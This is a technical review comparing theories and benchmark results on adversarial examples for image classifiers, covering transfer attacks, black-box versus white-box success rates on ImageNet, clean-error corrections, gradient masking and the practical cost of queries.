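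*TRS* attacked groups of CIFAR-10 networks with untargeted white-box PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. A group trained only for perpendicular gradients classified 0.0% of the attacked images correctly. Adding a penalty on gradient length at each training image raised accuracy to 15.7%, and penalising the largest gradient found nearby raised it to 50.5%. Smaller gradients also make each network harder to fool on its own, so these figures do not isolate the effect on transfer.

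The theory helps explain why an attacker wants a smooth surrogate, while a defender who trains several networks wants them to be smooth and to have perpendicular gradients. Smoothness makes the gradient at the original image a better guide to the loss further away. This helps an attacker if the surrogate's gradient is aligned with the target's, and hurts the attacker otherwise.

### Features that share directions inside a network

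A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer with n values has room for only n directions at right angles, but it can represent more than n features if their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because changing one feature also alters the values the network computes for others.

Suppose a layer has two values and stores features A, B and C along directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two directions is −0.5, so the network's reading of A is

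A − 0.5B − 0.5C

If an attacker raises A by 0.3 and lowers both B and C by 0.3, the reading of A rises by 0.6, twice as much as from changing A alone. The effect is much larger with many features. If a layer of 2,048 values represents 10,000 features in random directions, the typical overlap between two features is about 0.018. Shifting every feature by a small amount a, each in the more harmful direction, then moves the reading of A by about 176a. As in the linear explanation, many small changes add up, but here the changes are to features instead of pixels.

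Interference causes transfer only if different networks overlap the same features. That could happen if the data determine which features overlap, for instance because features that rarely occur together can share a direction with little loss of accuracy. Attacks should then transfer more between networks with similar training, and the arrangement of features should predict which classes an attacker can easily confuse. If the random starting weights determine the arrangement instead, interference would produce weaknesses specific to one network, like those that Nakkiran exploited. Most of the evidence comes from small artificial networks, where researchers can control how many features share a direction.

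This explanation differs from the one based on shared non-robust features on whether separating features would make a network robust. If interference were the only cause, giving each feature its own direction would be enough. But a single unit that averages 10,000 pixels has no overlapping features, and the invisible shift in pixel values still fools it easily. The relabelling experiment also suggests that interference is not the only cause, because a network that learned only from accidental overlaps should do poorly on natural images, where those overlaps do not indicate the class.

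### Weak transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

Adversarial images made using convolutional networks fool transformers less often than they fool other convolutional networks. This difference is hard for explanations of correlated decision boundaries to account for, because both kinds of network can learn from the same images.

Adversarially trained networks are also more vulnerable to examples made on a similar architecture. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made untargeted examples on small ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and tested them on larger ones. When both networks were adversarially trained, convolutional targets correctly classified only 9.0% of the images made on convolutional surrogates. For the only pair of transformers, the figure was 12.0%. The average over all 32 pairs was 13.2%, so if every pair counts equally, the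 ten pairs that combine a convolutional network with a transformer must average about 22%.

The linear explanation does not predict this gap. If every network resembled the same linear classifier, a transformer should be about as good a target as another convolutional network. The simplest version of the data account does not predict the gap either, because the useful patterns in the images are the same for both designs. The account can explain the gap if the two designs find different patterns easier to learn, which Engstrom and colleagues explicitly allow for. *Defense That Attacks* gives this version some support. Attacks transferred well from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, and from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, even with standard training. They also transferred well from EfficientNet to MobileNetV3, which borrows elements of EfficientNet's design.

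A sharper test would be to train transformers on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. If the transformers learned less from these images than convolutional networks do, the difference would lie in the features. If they learned just as much, the difference would more likely lie in the distance to the boundary or in the attack.

Attacks that average out the surrogate's peculiarities narrow the gap. Demontis and colleagues' account predicts this, because averaging makes the surrogate's loss more stable. Their account can also attribute lower transfer between designs to a smaller cosine, but one has to measure the cosine first. The interference account predicts lower transfer if the two designs arrange the same features differently, which would be hard to check in networks of this size.

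### Why adversarially trained surrogates transfer better

Awad and colleagues found that attacks built on adversarially trained networks are strong, even though adversarial training makes the networks themselves harder to attack. They trained 36 designs against ℓ∞ changes of only 2/255 and compared some of them with standard versions. The attack, MIG, adds up gradients along a series of images that brighten from black to the photograph, and combines the result with momentum. The table shows how many of 2,000 attacked images the targets still classified correctly, so lower figures mean more transfer. The budget is again 16/255, and each figure is an average over 32 pairs of networks.

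| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates worked better against both kinds of target, but by 35 points against adversarially trained networks and only 6 against standard ones. These accuracies also count images that the targets misclassified before any attack. The adversarially trained targets classified only about 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly, so attacks from standard surrogates lowered their accuracy by much less than the 48.1% may suggest.

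Awad and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that people would recognise and that most networks use. For an image of an ostrich, the pixels that mattered most to an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 lay on the head, body and legs. A standard DenseNet-121 relied more on feather texture and background. A few such maps of pixel importance illustrate the idea but cannot show that these features cause adversarial examples to transfer between networks.

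Under a strict reading of the non-robust features account, attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates should transfer worse, because adversarial training removes the fragile patterns that networks are supposed to share. The size of the attack may explain why they transfer better. Changes of 16/255 are eight times as large as those the surrogates were trained against, so they can alter features that withstand 2/255. When Ilyas and colleagues kept to the training budget, a new network learned almost nothing about the target class from changes made on an adversarially trained network. The advantage of these surrogates should therefore shrink or disappear as the attack budget approaches the training budget.

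*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a reason why the advantage extends to standard targets. It argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. An attack on the robust version of a pattern would then disturb the non-robust version too. The paper uses this link to make targeted examples that transfer well.

Smoothness predicts the advantage of adversarially trained surrogates more directly than shared robust features do. Adversarial training makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input, which should make the surrogate's gradients steadier. Smoothness also explains why adversarially trained targets resist standard surrogates, since these targets have smaller gradients. But smaller gradients should make them harder to fool from any surrogate, and adversarially trained surrogates fooled them more easily than they fooled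 standard targets. Explaining that result requires closer alignment between adversarially trained networks, which shared robust features could provide, so the two accounts work better together than either does alone.

The linearity and interference explanations are less informative about transfer involving adversarially trained networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training changed a network's weights considerably. Under the linearity explanation, this should reduce transfer by moving the network away from any linear classifier it shares with standard networks. Under the interference explanation, transfer should improve if adversarial training removes accidental overlaps between features, because the attack would then have to change the features themselves.

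At smaller budgets, adversarially trained surrogates still help against similar targets, though success remains low. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and counted a changed prediction as a success. The success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.4% against a standard network to 2.2% against an adversarially trained one. The success rate of BASES, which combines several surrogates with queries, rose from 1.3% to 12.6% against the most robust targets when its surrogates were also robust. Averaged over attacks and targets, robust surrogates raised success by 6.5 percentage points.

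Djilani and colleagues also note that researchers have tested most theories of transfer with larger budgets, older networks or undefended targets. These theories include linearity, shared features and gradient similarity, which help explain transfer between standard networks but may not do so for defended ones.

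## How black-box success compares with white-box success on ImageNet

White-box and black-box success rates are comparable only if both evaluations used the same target network, images, norm, perturbation budget and goal, and handled images that the target already misclassifies in the same way. A black-box rate must also be reported with its query limit. NES did better in a targeted test (99.2%) than in an untargeted one (77.8%) only because the targeted test allowed a million queries per image instead of 10,000.

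The choice of images matters less when the sample is large. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one image per class, and the attacks ranked the same in every set. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 images and about 1.6 points with 1,000.

The table collects tests that nearly meet all the conditions. Every attack is untargeted with an ℓ∞ budget, and each row uses one network. A dash means there is no matched evidence.

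| Target | Budget | White-box | Score-based | Label-only | Transfer, no queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.05 | 99.9% | 98.5% | – | – | Moon and colleagues |
| Inception v3 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 81.3% | – | – | Moon and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | 16/255 | 100.0% | – | – | 98.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| ViT | 16/255 | 100.0% | – | – | 90.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 14.4% | Djilani and colleagues |
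| ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 9.7% | Djilani and colleagues |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 9.0% | Djilani and colleagues |

The score-based attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image on Inception v3. On the adversarially trained networks, the score-based and label-only attacks could each make up to 1,000. The transfer figures are the best single-surrogate results in each test, excluding attacks that train a separate network to generate the changes. One of the excluded attacks, LTP, reached 99.8% on VGG-16. Both transfer rates on standard networks come from OPS with a ResNet-50 surrogate. For the adversarially trained networks, the surrogate was also adversarially trained. The white-box rate on VGG-16 comes from an attack on four networks at once, including VGG-16.

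On standard networks, the gap between white-box and black-box success depends mostly on the perturbation budget. On Inception v3, it was 1.4 percentage points at a budget of 0.05 and 18 points at 0.01. Zheng and colleagues ran score-based attacks on a ResNet-50 at a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, and the best succeeded on only 31% of images. They conclude that attacks combining surrogates with queries keep high success rates even with very small changes, but at this budget the best such attack, MCG, only tied with Square Attack, which has no surrogate.

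The missing label-only figures matter little at 0.05, because in a separate test three label-only attacks reached 100% success on a ResNet-50 within 5,000 queries, and no white-box attack can do better. The missing figures matter more at small budgets, where success rates are far from 100%.

Transformers do not resist white-box attacks any better than convolutional networks do. Zheng and colleagues attacked twelve networks from the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin families with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, and none withstood an attack built on its own gradients. The low transfer rates to transformers therefore come from a mismatch between surrogate and target. Attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and Swin, which is a transformer, so whether two networks shared a basic mechanism did not reliably predict how well they matched.

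The gap is widest on adversarially trained networks, where the white-box attack succeeded two to three times as often as the best black-box attack in the table.

### The effect of clean errors

Researchers have three ways to count images that the target already misclassifies, and the choice can change a success rate severalfold. Suppose a network classifies 60 of 100 images correctly. An attack makes it mislabel 6 of those 60 and switches 12 of the other 40 from one wrong label to another.

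- If the researchers discard the 40 misclassified images, as Moon and colleagues do, the success rate is 6/60, or 10%.
- If they count every image that ends up with a wrong label, as Wang and colleagues do, it is 46%.
- If they count every image whose label changes, as Djilani and colleagues do, it is 18%.

This explains an odd result in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Nearly every attack, weak or strong, "succeeds" on about 40% of images against the adversarially trained model. Iterated FGSM scores 39.7% and momentum 40.6%, although momentum does far better against VGG-16, with 57.9% to iterated FGSM's 36.5%. The lowest rate on the adversarially trained model is 38.4%, from ADA, an attack that trains a network to generate the changes.

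Most of the 40% is almost certainly mistakes the model would make without an attack. Zheng and colleagues used two adversarially trained ResNet-50s that misclassified 36% and 45% of unaltered ImageNet validation images. The benchmark may use a different model, and it uses a different set of images. But unless ADA accidentally corrected some mistakes, the benchmark model's error rate on unaltered images cannot be much above 38.4%.

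If c is the share of clean errors and s the reported rate, the success rate a on images that the model first classified correctly is

a = (s − c) / (1 − c)

provided that misclassified images stay misclassified. The table applies this to two plausible values of c.

| Attack | Reported | If clean error is 38.4% | If clean error is 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 39.7% | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Momentum | 40.6% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
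| L2T | 48.6% | 16.6% | 19.7% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 52.6% | 54.4% |

The correction makes the weak attacks look much weaker and widens the differences between attacks. DRA's reported success rate is less than twice that of iterated FGSM, but its corrected rate is at least nine times iterated FGSM's corrected rate.

High success rates on accurate models change little when images the model already misclassified are excluded. Iterated FGSM fooled ViT on only 7.5% of images, so ViT's error rate on the unmodified images is probably no higher than that. OPS's 90.6% success rate would then still be about 90% on the images ViT first classified correctly.

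### Networks hardened against white-box attacks

*RobustBlack* is the most direct test of whether a network that resists white-box attacks also resists black-box ones. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then extended the test to nine defended networks (eight according to their abstract) from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models.

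On the standard ResNet-50, LGV succeeded on 90.1% of images without querying the model. TREMBA, which uses surrogates to learn a compact space of promising changes and then searches it with queries, succeeded on 89.6%. No attack succeeded on more than 17% against the adversarially trained version.

The next table gives untargeted success rates on seven of the defended networks. The surrogates had only standard training. The white-box figures come from AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, most of which use the target's gradients. BASES and TREMBA use both surrogates and queries.

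| Defended network | AutoAttack | BASES | TREMBA | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| ViT-S with convolutional first layers | 34.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L and Swin-L combined | 25.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

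Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. This holds for large differences in robustness. The Swin and ConvNeXt networks, whose adversarial training included heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining, resisted every kind of attack better than the ResNets did. But the proxy fails for small differences, since AutoAttack succeeded most often against ResNet-18, while transfer attacks succeeded slightly more often against ResNet-50 than against ResNet-18.

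The combined network is the clearest exception. It had the lowest AutoAttack success rate, but the BASES success rate against it was almost four times the rate against Swin-L. The combined network mixes the outputs of a robust network and a standard one, and the researchers suspect that attacks built on standard surrogates exploit the standard network.

The low rates are partly due to the choice of surrogates. With adversarially trained surrogates, BASES reached a 12.6% success rate on Swin-L, about half of AutoAttack's. That attacker had an unusual advantage, because one of the surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller network of the same design that the same researchers had adversarially trained in the same way.

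The researchers also compared gradients on 1,000 images. Robust networks' gradients aligned better with those of other robust networks than with those of standard ones, even across very different designs. This closer alignment would explain why robust surrogates work well against robust targets.

Some attacks gain little from a robust surrogate because they damage its robustness. LGV collects variants of its surrogate by retraining it at a high learning rate. When Djilani and colleagues started from a robust network, all ten variants they tested had no robustness left. Ghost networks, which only vary the strength of the shortcut connections, kept an average robust accuracy of 51.5%. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-18, a robust surrogate raised Ghost's success rate from 1.1% to 14.2%, but LGV's only from 2.2% to 2.8%.

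The limit of 1,000 queries probably lowers the success rate of Square Attack, which was the strongest pure query attack on every defended network where the paper gives its rate. The paper reports a 79% success rate for Square Attack on the standard ResNet-50, although another passage appears to attribute the same figure to a test with a larger perturbation budget and more queries. A rate of 79% under the 1,000-query limit fits earlier evidence. On a ResNet-50 with the same perturbation budget as the 1,000-query test, Square Attack needed 652 queries on average when it was allowed 10,000, so a limit of 1,000 would stop many attacks before they succeed. More queries would probably also raise the rates on defended networks, though by how much is unclear.

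### Larger budgets and stronger transfer attacks

The results for OPS and DRA seem to contradict *RobustBlack*. After correction for clean errors, DRA still fools the benchmark's adversarially trained model on more than half of the images, using no queries and a surrogate that started from standard training. *RobustBlack* also tested a budget of 16/255, but its best transfer attack from a standard surrogate succeeded on 18.0% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

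The two tests used different attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested neither OPS nor DRA, so their finding that advanced black-box attacks fail against simple adversarial training covers only the 13 attacks they chose. They also did not retrain their standard surrogates as DRA does.

DRA's advantage probably shrinks at a budget of 4/255. Zheng and colleagues varied the budget for 30 transfer attacks and found that most gained from a larger budget at about the same rate. DRA and three others gained much more, and lost more when the budget was small. These attacks are designed to add features that make the image look like something else, which requires a larger budget. In one example, the predicted label for images from an attack related to DRA changed from "dam" to "jellyfish" and then to "bubble" as the budget grew, and the bubble pattern had an effect only once it was plainly visible.

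A budget of 16/255 is also four times what many of these networks were trained to withstand. A white-box attack with that budget would probably succeed on most images too, but neither comparison includes one.

Defences that clean or randomise the image protect less well against the best transfer attacks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, OPS fooled DiffPure on 88.9% of images. The weakest attacks fooled it on under 9%, so mistakes on unaltered images account for little of OPS's success rate. Against randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common label, DRA succeeded on 85.7% of images and iterated FGSM on 26.2%. Both attacks had the usual budget of 16/255.

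### What BlackboxBench adds

*BlackboxBench* covers all the main types of black-box attack in one code base. Most of its tests use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, about half of 16/255 and twice 4/255. Untargeted query attacks could use up to 10,000 queries per image, and targeted ones up to 100,000.

The best label-only attack on ResNet-50 was CISA. Like MCG, it uses a surrogate model. The best untargeted transfer attack was SIA, which divides the image into blocks and transforms each block differently before computing the gradient.

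Zheng and colleagues also tested 98 pairs of transfer attacks. The best pair, SIA with an ensemble of five surrogates, averaged 78.5% untargeted success across 17 networks. This figure overstates transfer because the five surrogates are among the 17. If the attack fooled all five every time, its average on the other twelve was about 70%.

Some images resisted every query attack or used up a large share of the queries. Plots of the decision boundaries around a few of them show that they lie far from any boundary, while easy images lie close to several. PGD still reached its target label on the hard examples that Zheng and colleagues traced. Its path looped and moved sideways, but each step used the exact gradient. NES took a smoother path but needed many more evaluations of the network. A few images far from any boundary can therefore cause most of the difference between white-box and black-box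 success when the query limit is low.

The results on defended networks should be treated with more caution. Zheng and colleagues report that two label-only attacks, RayS and SignFlip, succeeded on more than 70% of images under every defence, including adversarial training, in targeted tests with 100,000 queries. Yet AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, even though it had access to gradients and any wrong label counted as success. In a targeted test by Yuan and colleagues, RayS failed on every image of an undefended network with a much larger perturbation budget, though it was limited to 5,000 queries. Differences in perturbation budget, starting image and training may explain part of these discrepancies, but a success rate above 70% still needs to be confirmed.

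### Comparing attacks at equal running time

Most tests of transfer attacks give every attack the same number of steps. Suya and colleagues argue that real attackers want the highest success rate they can get in the time available, however many steps that takes, and that a fair test should therefore give each attack the same running time. In their own evaluation, equal running time let some attacks run for more steps and reach higher success rates.

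The amount of computation per step varies widely between attacks. In the set-up of Djilani and colleagues, a ten-step attack passes images through the surrogate 10 times with momentum, 60 times with variance tuning and 150 times with Admix, which blends in parts of other images. At the speeds Liang and colleagues measured, an attacker could run BSR for more than 80 steps instead of ten in the time OPS needs for one image, or average over more transformed copies at each step.

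More steps can make some attacks less successful. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, most transfer attacks had levelled off by 50 steps, but several attacks that use momentum did best at ten steps and got worse with more. The researchers attribute this decline to a build-up of old gradients. Taking smaller steps or periodically resetting the accumulated gradients recovered most of the lost success. A ten-step limit therefore favours attacks with momentum, while a 50-step limit favours the others. Comparing attacks at equal running time would require tuning each one for that time.

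Running an attack for longer produces more candidate images, but the attacker can usually send only one to the target. Suya and colleagues therefore call for better ways to choose the image most likely to fool it. An attack that keeps fitting the surrogate may transfer worse, so the last image of a run is not always the best choice.

For attacks that also query the target, running time doesn't show how many queries they make. BASES makes about 2,000 passes through its surrogates but needs only about 20 rounds of feedback from the target, while TREMBA evaluates the target itself about 4,000 times. Computation on the attacker's own machine costs little, but the target's owner can charge for queries or refuse them. Tests of these attacks should therefore report running time and queries separately.

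On an undefended network, random search doesn't necessarily take more computing time than a gradient attack. Each gradient requires a forward pass and a backward pass, which together take roughly as much computation as three forward passes. Square Attack averages 73 queries on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, which is about as much computation as 24 gradient steps.

### When black-box attacks win

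White-box access never makes an attacker weaker, because an attacker with full access can always ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack. If a black-box attack beats PGD, that shows only that PGD was a poor choice for that network. The usual cause is gradient masking, where the network's gradients don't reliably point toward adversarial examples.

On MNIST, Andriushchenko and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 to attack a network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against ℓ∞ rather than ℓ2 changes. PGD with 100 random restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Anyone who relied on PGD would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

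A simple model shows how this can happen. Handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white, so a network can resist small changes by ignoring any pixel change below a threshold, say 0.3. Below that threshold, the gradient is zero. An ℓ2 budget of 2.5, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, changes each pixel by only 0.09, which has no effect. But the same budget can switch six pixels from black to white. PGD can miss this change because it relies on the gradient at the current image. Square Attack can find it because it concentrates its changes in small windows and tests the result.

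The real network is more complicated, but the example fits defensive distillation, which stopped FGSM but not the label-only Boundary Attack. Moon and colleagues' random search narrowly beat PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but the margin is too small to show gradient masking, since a few more restarts of PGD could reverse it.

AutoAttack guards against gradient masking by including Square Attack. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published it in 2020 as a combination of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and the third uses gradients to look for the nearest decision boundary. Square Attack runs last, only on images where the other three have failed. A network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

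AutoAttack's success rate therefore includes black-box successes from Square Attack. If gradients mislead the first three attacks, Square Attack can still find adversarial examples. If it succeeds on many images where the others failed, the network may be masking its gradients. Because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, another black-box attack can hardly beat it without finding adversarial examples that Square Attack misses.

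It is unclear how often Square Attack succeeds on current ImageNet models when AutoAttack's gradient attacks fail, because Djilani and colleagues and the RobustBench ranking give only AutoAttack's combined result. But Square Attack could not replace the gradient attacks. On its own, with 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 16.1% of images on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, while the full AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8%. On Swin-L the rates were 8.7% and 26.0%.

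A defence can also mislead attackers who see scores rather than gradients. AAA, one of the defences that Zheng and colleagues tested, changes the scores slightly so that an attacker who follows them moves the image in the wrong direction. It sharply reduced the success of score-based attacks. The protection applies only to attacks that rely on the scores, which label-only and transfer attacks don't, so it does not show that the network has fewer adversarial examples.

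### What queries cost in practice

Suya and colleagues name three things that limit queries outside the laboratory: price, rate limits and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion.

The average query counts in most papers understate the price because they leave out failed attacks. An attacker pays for those too. If an attack fails on a share f of images after Q queries each and needs m queries on average when it succeeds, the cost of one success is

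m + Q · f/(1 − f)

With a limit of 10,000 queries, the untargeted NES attack on Inception v3 has a reported average (m) of 1,735 queries and a failure rate (f) of 22.2%, so it needs about 4,590 queries per success, counting failed attacks. Square Attack has an average of 197 and a failure rate of 0.3%, so it needs about 227. The reported averages differ by a factor of nine, but the queries needed per success differ by a factor of 20. Both tests used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. At the price given earlier of $2.40 per thousand queries, a success would cost about $11 with NES and 55 cents with Square Attack.

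Adversarial training makes black-box attacks much more expensive. Square Attack failed on 91.3% of images against an adversarially trained Swin-L, with 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The queries used on failed images alone come to more than 10,000 per success, or about $25. An attacker who needs to fool the model on one particular image may fail however much they spend.

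If a rate limit allows one query per second, 197 queries take just over three minutes and 10,000 take almost three hours. The 2.7 million queries of the label-only attack from 2018 would take a month.

Query attacks can also be recognised because an attacker sends hundreds of nearly identical images in a row, while an ordinary user sends different photographs. A service can keep a short fingerprint of each recent image and look for unusual clusters. This monitoring may wrongly flag honest users who send similar images, such as successive frames of a video. It does not protect against a transfer attack, in which the target receives only the finished image.

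Services can also make each answer less informative. Zheng and colleagues tested a defence called RND that adds random noise to every query. It raised the number of queries attacks needed but did not reduce their success rates by much. Against adversarially trained networks, attacks used about as many queries as on a standard network but succeeded less often.

These limits do not apply if the attacker owns the device that runs the classifier. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps the weights encrypted. The attacker cannot read the weights or compute gradients, but can query the model as often as the hardware allows.
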